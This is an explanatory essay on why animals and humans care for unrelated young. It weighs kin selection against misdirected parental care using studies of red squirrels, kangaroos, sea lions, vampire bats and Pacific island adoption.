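# Why evolved care extends to unrelated young in humans and other animals

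## Why caring for unrelated young is a puzzle

Alloparental care is care that an animal gives to young that are not its own offspring. Biologists have recorded it in insects, fish, birds and mammals, including humans. Much of it goes to younger siblings, nieces and other relatives, but some goes to unrelated young, which is hard to explain with evolutionary theory.

*Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* (Razik, Brown and colleagues, 2021) describes one adoption in a captive colony in Panama. Two adult females, Lilith and BD, were caught 340 km apart and first met in a flight cage in July 2019. Over the following weeks, BD became Lilith's main grooming partner and fed her regurgitated blood. Lilith gave birth in August and died of an illness 19 days later. BD had shown no sign of pregnancy or milk when the two met, but she was lactating by the day Lilith died. She nursed, groomed and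 fed the orphan until the study ended some seven weeks later. None of the 20 other adult females gave the orphan comparable care.

A vampire bat raises one pup at a time and weans it at about nine months, so a female who takes on another female's pup will presumably have fewer of her own. Most mammals use a lot of energy to make milk. König, in *Cooperative Care of Young in Mammals*, reports that a house mouse must make about 100 ml in three weeks to wean seven pups, and that the more she makes, the later her next litter comes. An animal that defends young against a predator can die doing so. Even babysitting takes time that the sitter could have used to look for food.

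Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves than rival versions do. Suppose a gene leads its carriers to nurse unrelated pups. The carriers end up with fewer pups of their own, while the parents of the pups they nurse end up with more. Those pups are no more likely than any others to have the gene, so it seems to help rival versions spread. Over many generations the gene should disappear, yet animals still care for unrelated young.

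### Kinds of care, and how common they are

Helpers carry, guard, warm and groom infants and bring them food. Allonursing is nursing young that are not one's own. Adoption is lasting, parent-like care of a particular young animal or child by someone other than its genetic parent, and it may include all the other kinds of care. Anyone who gives any of this care is an alloparent. An "allomother" is a carer of either sex other than the mother, so the term can include the father.

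The most commonly cited figure is 120 mammal species, from a 1982 review by the biologist Marianne Riedman, but later authors disagree about what she counted. King, Forsyth and colleagues (2015), in *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos*, cite the review for at least 120 species with alloparental care of any kind (nursing, feeding, guarding, carrying, grooming) and call adoption rare. Razik and colleagues cite it for 120 species with adoption. *Breaking bonds*, a 2025 paper on sea ducks, cites it for adoption and brood merging combined, in over 120 mammal and 150 bird species. The safest reading is the broadest, that by 1982 observers had reported some care for another's young in about 120 mammal species.

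Later estimates of the share of mammals that do this range from 3% to 50%, mostly because they use different definitions. Jamieson and Kohl (2026), in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, estimate that 30–50% of species show some form of alloparental care and that 10–20% breed cooperatively, meaning that group members other than the parents regularly help to raise the young. König gives 15% for care within social groups. The 3% comes from a stricter classification reported by Ben Mocha, Scemama de Gialluly and colleagues (2023) in *What is cooperative breeding in mammals and birds*, which also gives 9% for birds. They show that such lists can be inconsistent, too. They compared two lists of cooperatively breeding mammals that the same pair of researchers had drawn up five years apart, and 22% of the 37 species were classified as cooperative on one list and non-cooperative on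 the other.

Species lists can both overstate and understate how common alloparental care is. One unusual sighting can put a species on a list, and it is rarely removed, even after years of ordinary breeding. But Ben Mocha, Woith and colleagues (2025), in *An integrative, peer‐reviewed and open‐source cooperative‐breeding database (Co‐BreeD)*, rechecked the field records population by population and found regular alloparental care in 9–30% of the mammals they checked that earlier lists had classed as having none. So the true share is probably higher than 3%, though nobody has a firm figure.

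Allonursing is more common than the burden it places on the nursing female would suggest. *Revisiting non-offspring nursing* (MacLeod and Lukas, 2014) found that among wild mammals that live in groups, females regularly allonurse in 29% of the 24 cooperative breeders and 45% of the 83 other species, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a species can count as allonursing even if females give very little milk to young that aren't their own. *Getting fat or getting help* (Heldstab, van Schaik and Isler, 2017) cites tufted capuchin monkeys, in which 13% of suckling bouts involve a female other than the mother, and South American fur seals, in which about 3% do.

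Adoption is rarer still, and harder to count because researchers define it differently. King and colleagues require exclusive care, and by that definition 11 of the 326 young kangaroos (3%) in their six-year study were adopted. They quote a rate of 0.2% for red squirrels. The standard review of adoption in monkeys and apes, from 1986, deliberately left the word undefined and described cases that looked like adoption. *Infant adoptions in wild bonnet macaques (Macaca radiata)* (Anand, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) uses a working definition in which a macaque other than the mother gives an orphan primary care more than once a day until the orphan dies or the study ends. It reports five adoptions. In one, a young female carried a four-week-old infant, who vanished within a week of losing her mother. Only one of the five infants was still alive the following June. Several had more than one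 carer, so they would not count as adopted under a definition that requires exclusive care.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton pointed out that having offspring is only one of the ways a gene gets copied. An animal's relatives carry many of the same genes, inherited from the same ancestors. A gene that makes its carrier help a relative can therefore spread through the relative's offspring, even if the carrier has fewer of its own. Biologists call this kin selection. An animal's inclusive fitness is its own reproduction plus its effect on the reproduction of others, weighted by how closely each is related to it.

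The weight is relatedness, written r, which measures how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two random members of the population. For full siblings, r is about 0.5. If a young animal has a rare gene, it inherited it from its mother or father, and that parent had a one in two chance of passing the same copy to a brother or sister. Relatedness is also 0.5 between parent and child, 0.25 between half-siblings, 0.125 between first cousins and 0 between non-kin.

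Two strangers of the same species share nearly all their DNA, but helping a random stranger benefits each version of a gene in proportion to how common it already is. The benefit therefore doesn't make the helping version more common, and helping still reduces its carriers' own survival or reproduction. This is why relatedness, r, is measured against random members of the population. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when two animals are less genetically similar than average. King and colleagues estimated r from nine genetic markers and got an average of 0.48 between kangaroo mothers and their own young, and −0.03 between adoptive mothers and the young they adopted.

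Hamilton's rule states when selection favours costly help:

rb > c

Here b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper, both in numbers of offspring. Suppose a young female can feed her orphaned infant sister, who will otherwise die. If the sister lives, she will raise three offspring on average, so b = 3. The helper will have one fewer offspring of her own, so c = 1. With r = 0.5, rb is 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours helping. Counting gene copies gives the same answer. Three nieces or nephews, each with a one-in-four chance of carrying a rare gene of the helper's, add 0.75 expected copies, while the lost offspring would have added 0.5.

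If the orphan is a stranger and everything else stays the same, r = 0 and rb is 0 × 3 = 0, which is less than the cost of 1. Raising b changes nothing, because when r is zero, no benefit to the recipient can outweigh any cost through kinship. Distant kinship does not help much either. In wild vampire bat colonies, average relatedness is around 0.08, so the benefit of helping a random colony-mate would have to be more than twelve times the cost.

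Only two explanations remain for how a gene that leads to care for unrelated young could persist. Either the care increases the carer's own reproduction (a direct benefit, as opposed to the indirect benefit that comes through relatives) by at least as much as it reduces it, or selection never favoured this care in itself and it is a by-product of something that selection did favour.

The size of c matters in any case. Excluding cooperative breeders, MacLeod and Lukas found regular allonursing in 66% of group-living species that bear litters and 31% of those that bear one infant at a time. One more infant presumably adds less to c when a female is already producing milk for a litter. Average relatedness within the group did not predict which species allonursed, though they had no relatedness data for many species, especially primates.

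### What a behaviour is for and what produces it

Hamilton's rule doesn't require an animal to know its relatives' r, or anything about genes. The rule concerns evolutionary function, or why selection favoured a disposition over many generations. The immediate mechanism behind the behaviour can be quite crude. A bird that feeds whatever gapes at it in its own nest will nearly always be feeding its own chicks, so its behaviour roughly fits the rule. Being in the nest is a kinship cue, a sign that usually goes with relatedness but can occur without it. If a stranger's chick gets into the nest and gapes, the bird will feed it too.

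Findings on the mechanism, mainly from rodents, fit this picture. Jamieson and Kohl argue that mothers, fathers and unrelated helpers probably share one brain circuit for care, because they all perform much the same acts, and that they differ in how readily hormones and experience switch it on. The circuit responds to pups' cries and smell. Female rats also find pups rewarding and will press a lever to reach them, in some experiments more often than for cocaine. Such a circuit can work without any estimate of kinship, though some species learn to recognize their own young, as ewes do by smell in the first hours after birth.

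A carer can be moved by real concern for an infant, with nothing else in mind, even if the capacity for that concern evolved for another reason, such as keeping the carer's own offspring alive. People sometimes take an evolutionary explanation of care to mean that a loving parent is really looking after some genes, which confuses the function of care with its mechanism. Similarly, humans like sweet fruit because the liking led their ancestors to eat energy-rich food, but a person eating a peach can simply enjoy it. Razik and colleagues make this point about adoption, which they say can be rewarding to the adopter even where it doesn't help the adopter reproduce. The word "altruism" adds to the confusion because in biology it means help that lowers the helper's own reproduction and raises someone else's, whatever the motive.

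The inference fails in the other direction too. Sincere concern for an unrelated child is no evidence that selection favoured caring for unrelated children.

### Four explanations and what would tell them apart

Researchers have proposed four main answers:

- Kin selection: carers mostly help relatives, and the genes for helping spread through the relatives' offspring.
- Misdirected care: the mechanism that normally serves an animal's own offspring responds to the wrong infant.
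- Returns to the carer: the carer gets something back, such as practice at mothering, an ally, a mate or help in its turn.
- Shared child-rearing in human ancestors: mothers came to depend on others to help raise their children, and this widened the range of children people respond to. Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents* puts the possible start of the change at about 1.8 million years ago, among highly social apes in Africa.

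More than one of these explanations can be true. Kin selection could have produced a tendency to help that occasionally extends to a stranger by mistake, and that stranger could later prove useful. BD's case fits several of the explanations. A hungry pup beside her may have triggered a maternal response, or she may have been extending a beneficial friendship to her friend's daughter. Her case is even harder to interpret because keepers supplied the blood, and every known vampire bat adoption has happened in captivity.

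Four questions partly separate the explanations. One is whether carers prefer kin when they have the choice. Kin selection predicts that they do, so chimpanzees, which have adopted both relatives and non-relatives, are an important test. Another question is what triggers care. If a cry, an infant's face or the hormones of late pregnancy are enough, whoever the infant's parents are, then misdirected care should occur whenever a stranger's infant is nearby.

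The bat BD groomed the orphan for an average of 52 seconds an hour and the colony's other juveniles for at most four. She was not unusually generous overall, ranking fifth among the females for grooming and feeding other adults. But she had spent weeks with the orphan's mother, which set this pup apart from the other juveniles. That experience is hard to interpret, because BD's care could have been an investment in a partner or only a response to familiarity as a cue of kinship.

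Another question is whether non-kin get as much care as kin. In humans, answering it means comparing adopted children and stepchildren with genetic children. For other mammals, König summarises a survey of field studies on 82 wild species. In 60% of the species, allonursing (nursing another female's young) was absent or limited to the young stealing some milk. In 30%, females nursed their own young substantially longer or more often than others' young, and in 10% they nursed both equally.

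## The view that kin selection explains it

Supporters of the kin selection view question how many of the infants that seem unrelated to their carers actually are. Field workers often know an animal's mother but not its father, so they can miss a half-sister or a niece. Some infants that receive care are unrelated, but kin selection could still explain their care if the carers follow a simple rule, such as helping any infant in the group, that mostly benefited relatives while it was evolving.

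Adoption in social species is a poor test of this view. Many of these species live in family groups, where there may be no unrelated orphans to adopt, and an adopter may gain an ally or a higher rank whether or not the orphan is related to it. Adoption in a solitary species is a better test because it avoids both problems.

### Five adoptions by red squirrels

North American red squirrels live alone, each defending a territory around a store of spruce cones. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, followed a population in the Yukon, Canada, for 19 years. Among 54,785 observed behaviours, they recorded 307 physical interactions between adults, excluding mating and family life in the nest, and all 307 were chases. Squirrels of this species are therefore unlikely to adopt young in order to gain allies.

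Researchers found five adoptions in 2,230 litters, in which a female nursed another female's pup until weaning. Four of the pups were 43 to 63 days old, around the age when pups first leave the nest. The fifth was much younger. Field workers found it in a nest, weighing 20.6 g among littermates averaging 13.7 g. Its ear notch and DNA matched those of a pup from a neighbouring litter born six days earlier. A pup that young can't walk to another nest, so the female had presumably carried it home.

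All five adopters were relatives of the orphan, with a relatedness (r) of at least 0.125. To test whether this could be chance, the researchers looked for every female within 75 m who was producing milk and had given birth within 19 days of the orphan's mother. They found 13 such females across the five cases. Each orphan had two to four candidates, exactly one of whom was a relative. If adopters had been drawn at random from these candidates, the probability of all five being kin would be 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1.0%.

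The orphans that nobody adopted are even better evidence. In 29 other litters, the mother died while another female with milk lived close enough to adopt, and in 27 of those litters none of the available females was kin. A relative therefore adopted in five of the seven cases where one was available, while no female adopted in the 27 cases where only non-kin were available.

### Estimating b, c and r

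Gorrell and colleagues also tried to measure every term in Hamilton's rule, which few researchers have managed for adoption. They measured costs and benefits by the number of pups still alive the following spring. They used 753 records of breeding seasons to estimate how a pup's chance of surviving falls as its litter gets bigger.

The benefit, b, is the orphan's chance of surviving in its new litter. The cost, c, is the drop in survival for each of the adopter's own pups, multiplied by the number of pups and by 0.5, her relatedness to them. The 0.5 is needed because both sides of the rule count pups, and her own pups also carry only half of her genes. The researchers took r from a family tree traced through mothers, so it is a minimum, since two squirrels may also be related through their fathers.

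The published results imply that each pup in a litter of two has about a 31.8% chance of reaching spring, and each pup in a litter of three about 28.3%. If a female with two pups adopts an orphan related to her by 0.125, rb is 0.125 × 0.283, or about 0.0353, and c is 0.5 × 2 × 0.035, or about 0.0351. Because rb exceeds c by only 0.0002, adoption barely increases her inclusive fitness. For a female with three pups, rb falls to about 0.031 and c rises to about 0.053, so adopting would reduce her inclusive fitness by 0.0217.

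The seven cases in which a relative could have adopted came out as follows:

| Female's own pups | Females with milk nearby (kin) | r used | rb − c for one orphan | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 (1) | 0.125 | +0.0441 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 (1) | 0.125 | +0.0002 | Yes |
| 0 | 2 (1) | 0.25 | +0.0882 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 (1) | 0.125 | +0.0002 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 (1) | 0.368 | +0.0079 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 (1) | 0.125 | −0.0217 | No |
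| 3 | 2 (1) | 0.125 | −0.0217 | No |

The sign is right every time, but this is weaker support for Hamilton's rule than Gorrell and colleagues claim when they call it strong. Two of the adopters had just lost their own litters, so by this measure c was zero and adopting any relative would have satisfied the rule. For two more, the result was only 0.0002 above zero, far less than the uncertainty in the survival estimates. The female with four pups satisfies the rule only because the researchers used a DNA estimate of her relatedness to the orphan, 0.368, with a standard error of 0.158. The family tree gave at least 0.25, and with 0.25 the result would be about −0.017. The two females who didn't adopt could also be misclassified. They would have gained by adopting if their true relatedness to the orphan was above about 0.21, and 0.125 is only a minimum.

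The estimate of b also assumes that an orphan dies if no one adopts it. This assumption is safe for a six-day-old pup but less safe for a 63-day-old, because red squirrels wean their young at about 70 days.

No female took more than one orphan. For the females with two pups, the published payoff for taking two is −0.0003, so stopping at one fits rb > c. But for the two females with no litter, a second orphan would have raised the payoff to 0.1120, and orphaned littermates were probably available. That figure is a little suspect, because the paper gives it for both females although one was twice as closely related to the orphan as the other. The evidence that females preferred kin is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their choices closely fit rb > c.

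### How a squirrel could tell

A female can favour kin only if she can tell which orphans are kin, and Gorrell and colleagues didn't know how she does this. In earlier experiments, newborn pups that researchers moved into other females' nests grew as fast as the females' own, so the cue apparently doesn't come from the pup itself. Gorrell and colleagues therefore suggested that a female recognizes the orphan's mother while the mother is still alive.

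She might do so by voice. Red squirrels announce their territories with a rattle call that differs from one squirrel to the next. Shonfield, Gorrell and colleagues (2017), in *Using playback of territorial calls to investigate mechanisms of kin discrimination*, played single rattles to 85 squirrels in 105 trials. The rattles came from kin who had shared a nest with the listener, kin who had not, and non-kin. The squirrels clearly heard them, as they looked towards the speaker in 44% of trials, compared with 3% beforehand, and rattled back in 42%, compared with 26% beforehand. But kinship made no difference to any response.

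The researchers then searched their data for an explanation. Squirrels rattled less at close kin (r = 0.5) when the recorded squirrel had been provoked by a trap or another playback, but only 38 trials used such recordings, and the effect of relatedness in them narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). A pattern found in a search like this is often a fluke, but an earlier experiment on the same population, with 53 trials, had found that squirrels rattled more at non-kin than at kin. Shonfield and colleagues conclude that red squirrels can recognize familiar kin but don't always treat them differently.

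They also point out that in the known adoptions the adopter and the orphan's mother were familiar with each other as well as closely related. The same adoptions would occur if females simply adopted the pups of neighbours they had grown up with. That would still be kin selection, with growing up together as the cue to kinship, but such females might also adopt the pups of unrelated nestmates.

Siracusa, Boutin and colleagues analysed 22 years of data on red squirrels in *Familiar neighbours, but not relatives, enhance fitness in a territorial mammal*. They found that squirrels survived better and had more young when they had lived beside the same neighbours for longer. Living near relatives made no difference. If squirrels routinely helped their kin, we would expect them to benefit from having kin next door.

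Averaging over all relatives may have hidden a benefit of living near kin. In *Benefits of living closer to kin vary by genealogical relationship*, Walmsley, Boutin and colleagues (2023) separated mothers, fathers, sons, daughters and full siblings in data on 679 squirrels. For a two-year-old female whose nearest close relative was a daughter, the predicted chance of surviving the winter was about 82% if the daughter lived 30 m away and 37% if she lived 130 m away. Daughters got no such benefit from living near their mothers, and Walmsley and colleagues suspect that the mothers were taking their daughters' food. If so, the mothers benefited from having kin nearby, but their daughters weren't helping them in the usual sense.

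Their data also suggest why adoption is so rare in this species. A squirrel had on average only 0.56 parents, offspring or full siblings within 130 m, so an orphan will seldom have a lactating close relative nearby.

### Helping everyone when most of them are relatives

The squirrels support the first part of the kin selection view, that carers choose relatives. The second part is meant to explain care by animals that don't choose. If most of the infants an animal meets are its relatives, the genes for helping may spread even if it helps every infant alike.

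Suppose 80% of the infants within a young female's reach are her half-siblings (r = 0.25) and the rest are unrelated to her (r = 0). Their average relatedness to her is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.2. A gene that makes her help whichever infant is nearest will spread if the benefit to the infant (b) is more than five times the cost to her (c), since 0.2 × b must be greater than c. One in five of the infants she helps is unrelated to her, and it benefits as much as a half-sibling would.

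She would do better still by helping only her half-siblings, if she could pick them out reliably. If b is 6 and c is 1, helping a half-sibling gains her 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 0.5, and helping a stranger loses her 1. With eight half-siblings and two strangers, she gains 8 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = 2 by helping all ten infants and 4 by helping only the half-siblings. But if she misjudges 40% of each group, she turns away many of her half-siblings, helps some strangers, and gains only 1.6. In this example, choosing is worse than helping everyone once she misjudges more than a third of each group.

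Meerkats seem to work this way. Duncan, Gaynor and colleagues (2019) report in *The Evolution of Indiscriminate Altruism in a Cooperatively Breeding Mammal* that helpers largely ignore relatedness when deciding how much to help pups or other group members. Their model gives the same result as the sum above: where most of the group are close relatives and animals make errors about kinship, helping everyone can bring more benefit than choosing whom to help. *Biased escorts*, a study of cooperatively breeding banded mongooses, notes that social insect workers also tell nestmates from outsiders but usually don't distinguish closer from more distant kin within the nest. In the mongooses, a pup's sex explained the pattern of care, and relatedness did not.

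If the young settle close to where they grew up, neighbours will tend to be related, as *Does kin discrimination promote cooperation?* explains. *Ecological and demographic drivers of kin‐directed cooperation in a social bird* describes two further causes in long-tailed tits: siblings move to new areas together, and relatively few birds contribute young to the next generation.

Relatives who live side by side, however, also compete for the same food and breeding places, so an infant saved by a helper may later crowd out another of the helper's relatives. In the model in *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, which accounts for relatedness among competitors, selection never favours help that lowers the helper's own fitness and is given to everyone alike, however large the benefit. The half-sibling calculation leaves out this competition,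 so it holds only where there is room for the extra survivors or where they move away before competing.

Field evidence on birds is mixed. *Variation in helper effort among cooperatively breeding bird species* reports that, across species, helpers do more where they are more closely related to the brood, and work almost as hard as the parents where relatedness (r) is close to 0.5. It also argues that kin-selected helpers will sometimes feed non-kin, because when care takes little effort and the possible benefit to kin is large, helpers lose less by accepting the occasional stranger than by turning away a relative. But within a species, differences in relatedness explain on average only about 10% of the variation in how hard helpers work, and in many species helpers assist non-relatives, as *Direct benefits explain interspecific variation in helping behaviour among cooperatively breeding birds*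 points out.

Those two findings are compatible. If helpers follow a rule that works on average, relatedness will explain much of the variation in helping between species but little of it within them. But then almost any pattern within a species fits kin selection, since even helpers who ignore kinship could be following such a rule. A proper test requires measuring average relatedness, which did not predict allonursing in MacLeod and Lukas's incomplete data and is very low in wild vampire bat colonies.

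### Adoption in Oceania

The most direct attempt to apply kin selection to human adoption came from studies of the Pacific islands, where families have long given children to other households to raise, often while both parents were alive. The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins thought these customs refuted the theory. In *The Use and Abuse of Biology* (1976), he argued that people everywhere decide who counts as kin by cultural rules, and that no society's rules follow genetic relatedness.

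Joan Silk, also an American anthropologist, replied in 1980 with a survey of adoption in 25 Pacific societies. She pointed out that kin selection allows for people raising other people's children, but predicts that they will prefer the children of relatives. In the societies she surveyed, most adopters were close relatives of the child.

Damas (1983), in *Demography and Kinship as Variables of Adoption in the Carolines*, tested Silk's conclusions against genealogies from Pingelap, an atoll in the Caroline Islands. The genealogies covered about 150 years and 223 adoptions. He could show an existing family tie in 168 of these (75%), which he puts at the low end of the range in her sample. Earlier studies had found such ties in 91% of adoptions on Romonum and 97% on Namoluk, two other islands in the Carolines.

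Family ties here include marriage, so the figures overstate genetic kinship a little. On Pingelap, eight of the 168 adopters were stepfathers or in-laws. Another 81 were uncles or aunts, 40 were grandparents and 11 were brothers or sisters. With one father who adopted his own illegitimate child, 133 adopters had an r of about 0.25 or more, accounting for 60% of all the adoptions. Some chimpanzees also adopt an orphaned sibling.

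These figures fit kin selection quite well when we consider the adopters' circumstances. Nearly half of the adopting families never had children of their own, and 93% had at most one child when they adopted. Like the squirrels that had lost their litters, they had few young of their own that adoption could harm.

The parents who gave the children away are harder to explain. On Pingelap, Damas found no support for Silk's suggestion that adoption evens out family size by moving children from parents who have too many to those who have too few. More than a third of the families gave up their firstborn, and over two-thirds of the adopted children left a home with one other child or none. The parents usually gave some land with the child. When Damas asked why parents agreed, people told him that it was the custom, or that they could hardly refuse a sister they loved.

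Kinship also cannot account for changes in how often people adopted. Of the children of women born between 1870 and 1894, 17.6% were adopted, compared with about 5% in the generation before and 5.4% among the children of women born between 1920 and 1944. People had relatives throughout, but infertility changed, which Damas traces mainly to venereal disease. The share of women without children rose from 8% to 25% and later fell to 13%.

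The 75% would also be more informative with a baseline for how often adopters would be kin by chance. In the squirrel study, the researchers counted the unrelated females who could have adopted. Pingelap had at most about 1,000 inhabitants, so a couple with no preference for kin would often have adopted a relative's child anyway. Without an estimate of how often, the Pacific figures show that adopters are mostly kin, but not that they choose kin.

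Many anthropologists object to the whole approach. David Schneider, whose fieldwork on the Micronesian island of Yap shaped his views, argued in 1984 that scholars had no good reason to define kinship by sexual reproduction. He thought that people who adopt create kinship where there is no blood tie. Marshall (2008), who had reported the figure for Namoluk, replies in the *Preface* to a journal issue on Pacific adoption that Schneider may have ignored one of the main facts about it, that the overwhelming majority of these children go to blood relatives. Anthropologists who make this objection also confuse mechanism with function. Islanders may think of kinship as something they make by feeding and caring for one another, and selection could still have favoured such care because the children were usually relatives.

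McKinnon (2008) points out in *Adoptive Relations in Theories of Kinship and Modernity* that calling a transfer "adoption" assumes the child first belonged to its birth parents. Among the Dani of highland Papua, a child belongs to its father's clan only if the father's family has paid bride-wealth, a marriage payment to the mother's family. If nobody has paid, the child belongs to the clan of its mother's father, and someone there may raise it. A survey would record this as an adoption by a grandparent or an uncle, although the Dani don't see anyone as having handed the child over. Marshall similarly asks whether grandparents who take in an unmarried daughter's baby, often in the house where the mother already lives, are just doing what grandparents do. On Pingelap in 1978, maternal grandparents had made eight of the 11 adoptions then in force. Counting such cases as adoptions raises the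 share that goes to kin, so any test of whether adopters prefer relatives has to record who feeds and houses the child, and who else could have.

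## The view that it is misdirected parental care

A parent that lives far from its relatives can still feed a stranger's young, as when a bird feeds any chick that gapes in its nest. On this view, such care is a mistake that persists under natural selection because a parent strict enough to always avoid it would sometimes reject its own young, which is usually a much greater loss.

### When to accept a doubtful infant

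Suppose an infant comes to a female for milk and she can't be sure that it is hers. Let p be the chance that it is. If she rejects her own infant she loses B, and if she accepts a stranger's she loses C. Rejecting therefore costs her pB on average, and accepting costs her (1 − p)C. Accepting is better when (1 − p)C is less than pB, which works out as:

p > C/(B + C)

If losing her own infant is ten times as bad as caring for a stranger's (B = 10 and C = 1), the threshold is 1/11, so she should accept any infant with more than about a 9% chance of being hers.

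A female seal that follows this rule may be wrong most of the times she feeds a pup. Suppose her own pup makes five of every 100 approaches to her and smells right to her 80% of the time, while other pups smell right 20% of the time. Her own pup will then smell right in four of the 100 approaches, and other pups in 19. A pup that smells right therefore has a 4 in 23 chance, or 17%, of being hers, but under the rule she should still feed it.

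In 1989, the biologist Kern Reeve published a general version of this model, in which animals become stricter or more lenient as the harm from each error changes and as strangers become more or less common. In *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), including Reeve himself, reviewed 361 papers that cite his model. Of the 45 papers that took a hypothesis directly from the model, about 80% found what it predicted, 9% found otherwise, and the rest had mixed results. Honeybees, for example, let more bees into the hive, both nestmates and outsiders, when nectar is plentiful and robbery matters less. But most of this research is on insects, and much of it concerns how they tell nestmates from outsiders, so it supports the general reasoning better than any particular claim about mammal mothers.

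Parents hardly need to recognise their own chicks if the chicks stay in the nest until they are ready to leave, because the parents only have to remember where the nest is. *Mine or my neighbours' offspring* reports an experiment in which researchers swapped chicks between the nests of little auks, a colonial seabird. Although each chick had a distinctive call, the parents raised the swapped chicks, which grew as fast as the others.

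### What the model leaves out

The model treats p as fixed, but a female can often learn more by checking for longer, though checking has drawbacks too. The review *Allonursing in Wild and Farm Animals* counts it as misdirected care when a mother notices a strange calf at her udder and lets it suckle. Some researchers think constant vigilance would be a greater burden on such a mother than losing the milk. C also varies widely, and a female with room for only one infant could lose her own by accepting another.

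The infants have no say in the model either, although they may have more at stake than the carer. Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, treat recognition as a contest between three parties. The carer and her own young put effort into accurate recognition, and the stranger puts effort into preventing it. When no party can do better by changing its effort, the chance that the carer chooses correctly is:

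1/(1 + jk)

Here k is what the stranger gains from a mistake, divided by what the carer's own young gain from accurate recognition, and j is how often strangers are in such a contest, relative to how often the carer's own young are. Suppose a strange chick would starve if the carer recognized it, while her own chick would get only a little more food, so that k = 4. If j = 1, she chooses correctly one time in five.

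The carer's own stake drops out of the formula because her young make less effort when she makes more. That result depends on how Sheehan and Reeve assume effort reduces fitness, and their model leaves out relatedness. Still, a chick fathered by another male could die if the male at the nest recognized it, so the result offers a reason why male birds typically feed such chicks.

### Kangaroos with the wrong young in the pouch

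The best-documented case of apparently misdirected adoption in a wild mammal comes from eastern grey kangaroos in Victoria, Australia. A young kangaroo starts making short trips out of the pouch at about six and a half months and leaves it for good at about ten and a half. King and colleagues recorded 11 adoptions, most of them around this stage, by females who were on average unrelated to the young. The young that survived to leave the pouch suckled from their adopters for another six months on average.

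Two pairs of mothers swapped young. Within each pair, the young were of the same sex and less than a week apart in age. Each mother nursed the other's offspring for at least six months and stopped caring for her own, and all four young lived to at least 59 months. Adopters generally spent little time near the biological mothers, so they were probably not keeping track of how their own young were doing, which makes it less likely that the swaps were cooperative.

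Four other adopters had a pouch young that disappeared, and one of these females kicked at her own offspring when it tried to follow her. Researchers caught another with two young in her pouch, and she then abandoned her own.

These losses make C much larger than in the example above. In the seven cases where King and colleagues could tell what became of the adopter's own young, four went to the other mother and three disappeared. If a mother who accepts the wrong young loses her own in three cases out of seven, C is about 0.43 times B, even without counting the milk. The threshold is then 30% rather than 9%, so a mother should be much choosier.

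Kangaroo mothers usually sniff a young animal before letting it into the pouch, and they are aggressive towards young that aren't theirs. King and colleagues suspect that mistaken adoptions happen when something frightens the group. A mother who stops to check may lose her own young in the confusion, so she lets one in and flees. A young kangaroo that has lost its mother must find an empty pouch by nightfall or die of exposure, so it has a strong reason to climb into another mother's. Where the two young differed in age by more than a week, the adopter ended up with the older and larger one, as we might expect if the young were competing for the pouch.

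Several other findings fit this account. The 11 females were more likely to adopt in years when many females had large pouch young, and their age and condition made no difference. In captivity, when keepers replace a female's pouch young with another of the right age, she readily accepts it, even if it is from another species.

Perhaps the most telling evidence comes from the 12 young in the study that lost their mothers at 12 to 17 months old, after leaving the pouch. No female adopted or nursed any of them, and females were generally aggressive towards them. If kangaroos adopted because they benefited from it, or because any needy young moved them to care, some of these orphans should have found a new mother. But they were older than the young that females did adopt, and too old for a pouch, so a female might treat a nine-month-old orphan differently.

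Adopted young kangaroos were no more likely to reach 21 months than the young that the same females raised in other years. This counts against the idea that antibodies from a second mother's milk improve a young kangaroo's chances of survival. Adoption could still have benefited them, since a pouch young without any mother would have died.

Adopting also didn't seem to harm the females' next attempt at breeding. Nine of the 11 had another large pouch young the following year, compared with 53% of females in general, though the difference could be chance. But Menário Costa, King and colleagues (2023), in *Early-life behavior, survival, and maternal personality in a wild marsupial*, report that juvenile survival in this population ranges from 8% to 89% between years. With so much variation, a moderate harm or benefit could easily go undetected in a sample of 11 adoptions.

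### Crowding and weak recognition in seals and sea lions

Researchers often attribute misdirected care to crowding, weak recognition or both. Crowding gives mothers more chances to make a mistake, but it should also make them more selective, because any given infant is less likely to be theirs. Sea lions and monk seals help to separate the effects of crowding from those of weak recognition.

California sea lions breed in colonies, and mothers and pups recognize each other well. *First Evidence for Adoption in California Sea Lions* (Flatz and Gerber, 2010) reports DNA tests of pups and the females nursing them on two islands in the Gulf of California. The female was not the mother in six of 109 pairs (6%) on San Jorge and nine of 51 (18%) on Los Islotes. These females were no more closely related to the pups than random females.

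Because most of the females had no distinguishing marks, the pup in some of these pairs may have been stealing a single meal. But mothers usually drive thieves off quickly, so Flatz and Gerber think that most were adoptions by females who had lost a pup. One such female, recognizable by her missing hind flippers, called for her pup for three days without an answer. Over the next two months, the researchers repeatedly saw her nursing another pup. It is hard to believe that she mistook it for her own, so poor recognition doesn't explain the nursing. Her care may still have been misdirected, in the sense that a strange pup set off a response that evolved for her own.

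Flatz and Gerber suggest that the islands differ in disturbance, environment or population make-up, but they could not say which of these matters. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, and we can't infer anything about crowding from it.

Evidence from New Zealand sea lions also suggests that tolerance can matter as much as recognition. *Fostering behaviour in New Zealand sea lions Phocarctos hookeri* reports that females that always nursed one pup at a time rejected 95% of the extra pups that tried to nurse, while females that sometimes nursed several at once rejected 46%.

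Unlike California sea lions, Hawaiian monk seal mothers are thinly scattered and poor at recognizing their own pups. In *Fostering behavior in Hawaiian monk seals*, Boness (1990) followed 30 mothers on a small island from when they gave birth until they stopped nursing, about 41 days later. Of these, 26 (87%) nursed at least one pup that wasn't theirs. Some did so only briefly, but on average the 26 spent 37% of their nursing effort on other females' pups. In 31 of the 42 cases where observers saw this care begin, two females with pups had just had an aggressive encounter, and nearly all of these encounters ended with the females swapping pups.

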